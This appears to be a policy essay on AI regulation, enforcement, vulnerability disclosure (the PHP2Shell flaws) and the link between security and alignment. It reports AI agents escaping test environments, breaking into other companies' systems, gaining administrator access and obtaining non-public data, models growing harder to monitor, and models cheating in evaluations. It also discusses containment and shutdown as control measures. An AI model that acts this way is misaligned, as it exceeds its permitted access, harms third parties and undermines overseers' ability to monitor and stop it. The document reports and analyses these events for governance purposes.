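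A law that sets a general duty and leaves the details for later protects nobody until those details are finished. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, depend on technical standards that were not ready. The EU has therefore postponed most of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, The Brussels Times reports in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The delay may do limited damage, because the risk in hiring and lending grows only with adoption, but the same delay in the code for frontier models would have been much worse.

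### A duty to follow one's own framework

California lets companies write the details themselves. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. A year later he signed SB 53, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models.

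California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but normally gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

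Under a law of this kind, companies' obligations change automatically whenever they improve or weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is compatible with SB 53 as long as the company publishes and explains the change. A company could also comply by promising very little. The law therefore enforces honesty about safeguards but does not require them to be adequate, so it sets no minimum for S in the notation above.

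Requiring companies to be honest about their frameworks is still useful. Before SB 53, a company that quietly ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. Now its employees, evaluators and competitors can compare its conduct with a published document, and the attorney general can sue if the two differ.

### Compulsory audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers to undergo outside audits. Auditors can change their tests as soon as a new risk appears, without waiting for legislators. Developers also cannot end these audits, as they could if the audits were voluntary.

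Requiring an audit does not by itself make a company respond to the findings. Casper and his co-authors found few documented responses to significant findings, and compulsory audits could produce more findings that go unanswered. Transformer reports that the draft Great American AI Act would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but not to implement the auditor's recommendations. Legislators could address this without giving auditors control of the company by requiring companies to reply publicly to each serious finding.

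Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed going further in 2019. In their "regulatory markets", private companies do most of the regulating:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve this result.
3. Each AI company has to buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which.
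4. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

The private regulators compete, so they have a reason to invent cheaper and better methods, and they can pay salaries that governments cannot. Two California bills contain parts of this idea. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules on their conflicts of interest.

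The obvious danger is that AI companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice and withdraw that regulator's licence, which is realistic if the harm is frequent. A government could compare error rates in loan decisions within a few months. Lax regulation is much harder to detect when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose the government will accept one catastrophe per company every 1,000 years, but a private regulator with 12 clients is so lax that the true rate is ten times higher, at one every 100 years. After five years, which is 60 company-years, there is still a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that none of its clients has caused a catastrophe.

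The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by something more common, such as how often agents escape from test environments. These escapes seem frequent enough to count, since OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). But if a licence depends on this number, the companies and their regulators both have a reason to underreport. Regulatory markets seem promising for everyday failures and rather weak for the disasters that frontier laws mostly target, unless someone independent counts the incidents.

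### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The state laws require similar measures, but the accord is voluntary. Trump described it as "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

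| Rule | In force | Companies covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | All providers, with extra duties for the most capable models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation |
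| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six signatories | None |

European penalties can be far larger than those under SB 53. Christoph calculates that the European maximum for Alphabet, which owns Google, would be more than €9 billion. Under SB 53, a single violation would cost the company at most $1 million.

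The accord can still have legal consequences. American law prohibits businesses from deceiving the public, so a company that advertises a safety promise and secretly breaks it may face a lawsuit, even if the promise was voluntary. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less, but laws such as SB 53 limit this option by requiring companies to publish a framework.

### What governments have enforced

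The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, less than a month after it gained its powers. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

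According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October how many break-ins their agents had committed, whether these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The Commission has not yet fined either company, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it plans to open formal proceedings in December or January.

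An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On this reading, the Commission can punish containment failures but may struggle to require better containment beforehand. This would be a serious gap, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The Commission might close part of it by arguing, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, that the break-ins show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

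California was the first to go to court. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He called the breach "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

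Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the breach. Even if both statements are true, they don't show that the earlier tests were careful enough. No court has ruled on the allegations.

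Bonta's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, not on SB 53. The unfair competition claim covers misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems. For the public nuisance claim, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people, and it argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Both laws are much older than frontier AI, and Bonta was able to use them within four months of the breach. That is very quick by legal standards, though a judgment may take years.

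The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court might instead count each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, for example, and reach a far larger sum. Even so, the state's more important requests are for the profits from the alleged misconduct and for an order to change how OpenAI works. Such an order could let a judge set safety rules for OpenAI that no legislature has written for the industry. That would be quick, but judges have less technical help than the AI Office, and the order would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

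The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive practices, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters in September. It has not yet announced a case from this inquiry.

### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If Trump vetoes an AI bill, overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if all members vote. Committees can open investigations without Republican support, and several incoming chairs have promised to do so.

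Bills that the old Congress does not pass will lapse, but their sponsors can introduce them again. Two of them matter most here:

- **H.R. 9363** would write CAISSI into law and give it $20 million a year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it really needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A place in law would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself let it publish or stop a model.
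- **The FRONTIER Act** is undergoing a rewrite by the Democrat Lori Trahan. Lau and colleagues relay a report that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, her co-author, has not agreed to the changes.

A business group has also asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting and for authority to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. That authority would give the United States a lawful procedure for halting deployment, as it did to Anthropic in June through export controls. Democrats have not settled which committee should handle AI, so Congress may spend the first months mostly holding hearings rather than passing laws.

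### Objections to regulation

A common objection is that large companies will capture the regulators. Governments need people who understand frontier models, and many of them come from the developers. AISI's chief technology officer, for example, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Governments also depend on developers for resources. HM Treasury is spending £100 million on a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but officials may still hesitate to offend donors who offer more than the government.

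Regulatory capture is a real problem, but having no regulation would leave companies to decide everything themselves. Publishing evaluations is a better response, because others can then spot a lenient one. The revenue limits in California and New York also answer part of the objection, because they spare small competitors the main costs. CAISI's experience suggests that evaluators need protection from politicians as well as from companies.

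Rules can also freeze current practice. If the law names a particular test, companies will keep passing it long after it has stopped being informative. This objection is strong against detailed statutes but weaker against the approaches described above. A code can still discourage better methods that it does not mention, but Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office lets developers comply in other ways. The Act would also not need to change for the Commission to ask about models that are becoming harder to monitor.

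Companies complain, with some justification, about conflicting state laws. Different reporting deadlines are easy to meet, since a company that reports within 72 hours will usually satisfy both California and New York. Audits are more expensive. If ten states each required their own audit of 12 companies, the small pool of auditors would have to produce 120 audits. States could avoid most of this duplication by accepting each other's audits.

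A federal law could replace the state laws completely, but California's attorney general and 23 others opposed an earlier attempt to do that through a federal agency (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would set a national minimum, overriding only weaker state laws. Companies would probably keep complaining, because stricter states could still have their own rules.

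The last major objection is that regulation drives investment elsewhere and helps foreign competitors. So far, the evidence from California, the obvious test, does not support this. An August report cited by the Los Angeles Times found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the national total, although SB 53 had been in force since January. Half of the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already based in California and for which SB 53 costs little, so the figures don't show how stricter laws would affect investment.

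Europe has more reason to worry, because it depends on models from American companies and could lose access to them or provoke retaliation. Soares reports that after the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". A fine under the AI Act could be ten times as large. The Commission might therefore hesitate to use its strongest powers even when it has a good case.

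## Cooperation between developers, governments and other sectors

Sharing information that somebody already has would do much to shorten the safeguard lag, such as a flaw in widely used software, an account of an incident, a good test method, or signs that criminals have adopted a new technique (threat intelligence). Even a regulator that hesitates to fine a company can warn it about a security flaw. Developers can also give outsiders early access to a model to help them prepare for its release.

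### Why organisations share too little

A company that shares something useful bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a company would have to spend $1 million to make an internal cyber test usable by other developers, and the test would save each of four competitors $500,000. The industry as a whole would gain $1 million, but the company would lose money and help its rivals.

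Disclosure also increases developers' risk of liability. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own count of more than 80 losses of control. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

Competition law gives developers good reason to avoid some agreements, such as a joint decision to delay their models, which could make them look like a cartel. It gives them much less reason to keep quiet about attacks, since the American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

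The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, tries to get around these obstacles. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't see what they exchange, but sharing has not brought every member up to the same standard. Google's model, for example, did much worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. A likely reason is that developers also need incentives to use what they already know. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) finds that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods.

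Incident reports are valuable because developers tend to make the same mistakes. When Irregular's test environments were misconfigured, Anthropic or OpenAI, whichever noticed first, might have spared the other the same problem by warning it promptly. According to OpenAI (2026), the company investigated the Hugging Face breach with the victim and brought in outside reviewers. It published its findings on 26 August. California's reporting rules don't guarantee this kind of exchange, because a report to the state does not automatically reach other developers.

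### The adaptation buffer

In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner of Georgetown University described an adaptation buffer, the time between when a few actors first have a capability and when it becomes widely available. She argued that nobody can permanently stop a capability from spreading, because it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, but that society can use the delay to prepare.

The delay before open-weight models catch up roughly indicates how long the buffer is. AISI estimates 4 to 8 months. Epoch AI, using its Capabilities Index, put the average at about 3 months in late 2025, and Casper and Mindermann estimate 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A defensive plan that takes a year therefore fits only the upper end of Casper and Mindermann's range.

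The real buffer could be shorter if someone steals a closed model or finds a jailbreak. It could also be longer, because developers of open-weight models may tune them to well-known tests, and an attacker still needs computers and some skill.

Defenders keep their lead when the buffer ends. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a buffer of four to eight months means the best closed models have a horizon two to four times as long as the best open ones. But a better model does little against a flaw that defenders have found and not repaired.

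### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites, including every WordPress site. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026) reports that a developer working for the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, had already noticed signs of one of these vulnerabilities in 2024. Nobody knew how to attack it, and the proposed repairs risked breaking existing programs, so the developers prioritized clearer problems and could not agree on a solution.

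In summer 2026 the foundation asked Calif, a security firm, to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that a Calif researcher had a way to exploit the old problem within two weeks, and that OpenAI's researchers identified it on the same day. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, later found both flaws independently.

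| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif starts its audit | – |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the first flaw | 0 |
| 24 August | Wiz reports a further route of attack | 13 |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports another | 38 |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on a decoy server | 67 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes | 71 |
| 26 October | The American cyber agency CISA confirms attacks | 76 |
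| 19 November | PHP fixes a flaw that gets around the October repair | 100 |

From August, OpenAI led a confidential coalition of PHP's developers, security firms, cloud companies and, later, governments. Such secrecy is normal because, as the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) explains, once the details of a vulnerability are public, every attacker has them before users have a fix.

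The flaws stayed secret for about ten weeks, but the secrecy then broke down within a day. On the afternoon of 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), and PHP moved its release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of a working demonstration. The next morning Chainguard, a security firm that had received the fix in confidence, released software containing it more than six hours early, so attackers could study the fix before most users could install it.

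Some of those who spread the news did not know it was secret. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026) quotes a self-employed consultant whose contact, and that contact's own contact, had both said there was no embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but defended his decision. According to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, he argued that attackers were already using the flaws, which others dispute, and conceded that it is unclear how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo. Amazon's decoy server recorded one attempted attack, which gives him some support but is weak evidence for a decision that affected millions of other people's servers.

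Leaks are hard to avoid in a large coalition. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 200 has an 87% chance. But a small group leaves out many of the companies that need time to prepare.

Governments reacted quickly once the flaws were public. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

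### Finding, fixing or installing

Calif found an attack 12 days after it started looking. The fix took 71 days, which is 58% of a four-month buffer or 29% of an eight-month one. These percentages understate how much of the buffer was used, because it started when OpenAI's model gained the ability, not when somebody first used the model on PHP.

Part of the repair time was unavoidable because the fix required major changes to the core of the language and new routes of attack kept turning up. But PHP's developers were also short-staffed. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Since July, the security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI makes such reports easy to write, but a person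 still has to check them. The foundation called the earlier delay a "structural failure" and now plans to let developers settle disagreements by majority vote.

Many sites were much slower to install the fix. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) followed 87,865 websites that ran supported versions of PHP but did not show the fix on 22 October.

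| Who installs updates | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of each cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Some cloud servers may have received the fix without changing their version number, so the second row is probably a little too low, but the difference is still very large. Even if cloud owners had kept up their pace after the second day, the remaining sites would have needed another three months, well past the end of a four-month buffer.

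The security company Censys found that about 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that reveal their version ran versions PHP's developers no longer support, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The developers published fixes for some old versions, but only as source code that owners had to build into their software themselves. Only about 8.8 million of the vulnerable services had a finished version to update to.

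So for websites whose hosting company installs updates, the delay was mainly in producing the fix, while for the rest it was mainly in installing it. These other sites also had less time to prepare than the estimates suggest, because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. That time ended when PHP published the fix, or earlier in the case of attackers who had seen the leak. UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP* cites Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance as saying that attackers now need hours or days to turn a technical demonstration into a usable tool, when they used to need one or two months.

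Owners who had updated promptly soon had to update again. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that PHP's November release fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical. One of them, which a security firm found with AI, bypasses the October fix. Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* (2026) notes that nobody had yet reported attacks using the new flaws.

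The workload is growing far beyond PHP. IPinfo counts more than 17,000 newly published software flaws a month in October and November, compared with about 4,000 a month in 2025. Attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of known flaws, and Daniel sees no sign that the share is rising. If it stays the same, attackers would exploit roughly 850–1,020 of each month's new flaws, compared with 200–240 a month in 2025. Organisations can safely ignore most of the 17,000 if they can identify the ones that matter to them.

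### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of the models OpenAI reserves for verified defenders, can check whether a suspected flaw is real and then write and test a repair.

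In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that these programmes had found 34 vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system, ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser, and a flaw in another operating system that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. To avoid overwhelming volunteers with reports, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme that covered PHP, has security engineers review findings before they reach a project's maintainers and help write the fixes.

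After PHP, OpenAI proposed a standard procedure for flaws that affect many products at once. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many others, such as hosting companies and firewall operators, get early notice.
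3. Governments join.
4. Maintainers tell a wider group once the plans are settled.
5. After release, everyone helps operators install the fix.

The maintainers would decide which organisations get early notice, based on how many others each one protects, how long it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. These criteria are sensible because they bring in the people who can protect the most sites while the group is still small. They would not have prevented the PHP leak by themselves. A simple addition would be to state the embargo in every message, with its end date and the name of someone who can lift it, so that nobody has to rely on second-hand information.

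### Whether defenders gain most from early access

Slow patching weakens the case for early access, because publishing a fix also exposes everyone who fails to install it.

Suppose defenders find a flaw, spend r days on a fix and then publish it. A share f of sites installs the fix at once, and attackers can go after the rest. If defenders had not looked, attackers would have found the flaw on their own after B days, and every site would have been exposed for the r days it takes to produce a fix. Looking early therefore exposes the slow sites for an extra B − r days, but spares the quick ones r days of attacks. It reduces the total exposure if:

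f > (B − r)/B

If r is 71 days, as it was for PHP, the share must exceed 42% for a four-month buffer and 71% for an eight-month buffer. Sites with managed hosting exceed both thresholds at 96%, while cloud servers that their owners update meet neither at 23%. By this measure, early discovery left the owners of neglected servers worse off, because attackers started looking for those servers months sooner.

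The calculation gives the same weight to a forgotten blog and a hospital's site. It also ignores firewalls and taking a site offline, neither of which would help against an attack nobody knows about. An attacker with a secret flaw would probably pick the most valuable targets first. Early discovery was therefore very likely right for PHP overall. Under the formula, a shorter buffer also strengthens the case for looking early, because attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway.

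Slow patching did less damage than many people feared. Three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. The attack was hard to carry out reliably on real servers, but that may change. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* relays a claim by the security firm Trail of Bits that it has an unpublished version that works on ordinary set-ups. Both flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and people with AI turned them into working attacks in days.

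Early access helps most when it goes to organisations that can act for many others. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had protections running about nine hours before the public announcement. These protections also covered non-paying customers and required no knowledge of PHP.

ITHome's *影响约 70% 网站* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also promised $1 billion to subsidise AI tools for providers of critical services with few security staff. This could help, but a hospital whose servers were already four versions behind needs someone to install updates and fix any problems they cause more than it needs another way to find flaws. Even experts face this risk. IPinfo cites the American intelligence chief's statement that patching had kept some systems from restarting during a days-long outage at the National Security Agency.

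OpenAI's long-term idea is a system that constantly scans the whole internet and either warns a site's owner or repairs the site itself. Direct repair would raise f without waiting for owners to act. But a faulty repair could break thousands of sites at once, and somebody would need legal authority to change other people's computers. OpenAI has so far asked only whether governments and operators should use a flaw to repair systems they own or have permission to manage. A narrow trial on a government's own forgotten servers would be a reasonable start.

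### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA, like hosting companies, can provide an effective safeguard outside the AI companies. A person who gets dangerous biological advice from a model usually still needs physical materials, and may have to order DNA. The manufacturer can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever model the person used, including an open-weight model whose trained refusals have been removed. Casper and Mindermann include worldwide screening of DNA orders among their research priorities.

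Screening synthesis orders has the same weakness as safeguards on models, because even if nine in ten suppliers screen, a determined buyer can look for the one that does not. This is a strong argument for requiring screening by law in every country with a synthesis industry.

AI can also make screening less effective. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past the software that checks orders. Before publishing, the team told the software's suppliers in confidence, and the suppliers' improved products caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The process resembles the PHP case, except that a handful of suppliers had to act instead of millions of website owners. In sectors where so few organisations need to act, even a short buffer may be long enough.

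### Cooperation between governments

Governments are fairly good at passing on warnings. The American, British, Australian, Canadian, Singaporean and EU authorities all issued alerts about PHP, according to Mint's *PHP2Shell vulnerability*. McHugh and Burrows (2026) report in *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* that Japan's prime minister shared her government's warning on social media. Sharing secret knowledge of a flaw is harder than repeating a public warning, because a state that learns of the flaw early may prefer to use it for spying.

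State institutes could also share the work of testing, so that ten of them don't each spend months building something like AISI's Zero Energy network. But a test that many people use is more likely to leak into a model's training data, and once it does, a good score means little. Institutes might do better to share designs and tools while keeping the exact tasks to themselves.

The Singapore Consensus shows that scientists from rival countries can agree on research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, Chinese academics, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. None of the listed contributors is from the American centre, CAISI. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann add society's resilience as a fourth main area of research, because growing misuse shows that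 prevention alone is not enough. They call for faster patching of critical infrastructure and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. However, the contributors wrote as individuals, and the document does not commit any government to fund the research.

China and the United States have gone a little further on incidents. After a summit between their presidents in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither side is likely to use the channel to reveal flaws that its intelligence agencies find useful. The channel would be more valuable if an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and attacked computers in the other. To investigators there, the attack would look like a skilled intrusion by a rival power, and a quick assurance that no government had ordered it could prevent retaliation.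 For that assurance to arrive in time, the developer would have to tell its government about the escape within hours, much sooner than the New York and California laws normally require.

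## Deployment security and long-term alignment

An AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company's computers is a security problem for that company and an alignment problem for the agent's developer. Researchers have often kept the two apart. They have classed security as a "near-term" issue, along with privacy and biased algorithms, and alignment as a "long-term" one, along with machines that far surpass people. These labels are too muddled for a manager to set the budgets for security and alignment by deciding how much to care about the future.

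### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people who use these labels run four questions together:

- **Capabilities:** does the issue concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do the effects on society come soon or in the distant future?
- **Certainty:** do people understand the issue well, or is it speculative?
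- **Extremity:** does the researcher care about harms of every size or mainly about the largest?

The answers don't have to match. For example, today's fairly simple algorithms could have lasting effects on inequality, which would be a long-term impact of a near-term system. The answers also don't match very well in the cases below, most of which come from earlier sections.

| Case | System needed | When the harm occurs | Certainty | Severity |
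|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes a bank's agent pay a thief | Exists now | At once | High | Low, since the bank can repay customers |
| A novice makes a biological weapon with a model's help | Exists now or soon | Perhaps within years | Disputed | Extreme |
| Agents break into another company during a test | Exists now | Already happened | Certain | Limited so far |
| A far more capable system escapes human control | Does not exist | Unknown | Speculative | Extreme |

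The bank's problem is a typical near-term issue, and the loss of control is a typical long-term one. The biological weapon and the break-in are harder to classify this way, because the first is a security problem with extreme consequences and the second is an alignment problem that has already happened.

Confusing the four questions also leads people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on when it would arrive. The disagreement was more about whether working on the problem today is important and likely to succeed.

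Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, say it is a mistake to treat the two as disconnected. Policies and collaborations developed for present problems could shape how long-term ones turn out, and people working on present problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those working on long-term ones. *Bridging the gap* suggests borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, people who fear fraud and people who fear a loss of control can both support keeping logs that an agent cannot edit.

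That kind of agreement is easy when a measure serves both aims. Four arguments bear on how often that happens, and they can all be partly true at once.

### Security work carries over

The most encouraging argument has three premises:

1. Developers cannot yet show that an advanced AI system is aligned.
2. Any system that they do not fully trust needs containment, monitoring and people who are able to stop it.
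3. Protecting today's systems produces these things, and staff who have practice in using them.

If all three premises are true, security work also reduces the danger from later, more capable systems. The second premise is hard to deny, since it is more or less what distrusting a system means in practice.

The third is easier to dispute, because a lot of security work is specific to one product. Fixing one program does not make the next one more secure, and a filter that recognises today's jailbreaks may be useless for a model that works differently. A company could do this work for ten years and be no better prepared for a system that tries to escape.

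This objection holds for many of the tools, but much less for the organisation that uses them. A company that has had to stop a training run in the middle of the night knows who has the authority to do it, whether the off switch works, and which alarms staff tend to ignore. Learning these things for the first time with a far more capable system would be very risky. The argument is therefore strongest for isolation, shutdown procedures and incident response, and fairly weak for filters against particular requests.

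### Security and alignment compete for money and attention

Another argument is that money, skilled people and public attention are limited, so devoting more to one problem leaves less for others, and the more dramatic or profitable problems tend to get more.

The argument that one kind of AI safety work distracts from another has come mostly from critics of long-term research. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Alignment researchers could also complain that security distracts from their work. Customers notice a leaked database much sooner than a hidden flaw in a model's goals, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for security first.

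*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than about extinction, and reading about catastrophe did not change that. In a University of Zurich summary, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

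This is good evidence against a simple claim about public opinion but weak evidence about budgets, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a ministry can fund two teams with the money for one. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

A better objection to the scarcity argument is that the total safety budget can grow. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety, 40% of it on alignment. If a serious incident leads it to double the total and cut alignment's share to 30%, alignment funding still rises from $40 million to $60 million. But experienced researchers and computing power are hard to add quickly, whatever the budget. Security engineers and alignment researchers mostly come from different professions, so the two fields probably compete hardest for computing power and for the few people who can do both.

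### What the British institute dropped with the word "Safety"

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

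Ministers presented this as continuity. Kyle told the UK Parliament that the priorities were those the team had "always focussed on". But his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Rishi Sunak had wanted it to explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks when he set it up in 2023. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

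The institute seems to have continued its alignment research after the change. Its earlier remit, according to The Independent, included the risk of AI becoming autonomous and the effectiveness of safety measures. Since the change, it has tested alignment by simulating situations in which GPT-6 Astra could attack outside targets without being asked, and it has published work on models that cheat in evaluations. However, published work is only a rough guide to how an institute divides its money, and the new criminal misuse team may have taken people from elsewhere.

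In the terms used by Prunkl and Whittlestone, the institute stopped covering some of the most certain and immediate harms and kept the extreme ones. The subject it explicitly cut was a near-term one, though the word "Security" might suggest a move from the long term to the near term. The change gives people affected by a biased hiring system good reason to object, but it is much weaker evidence that security work displaces alignment work.

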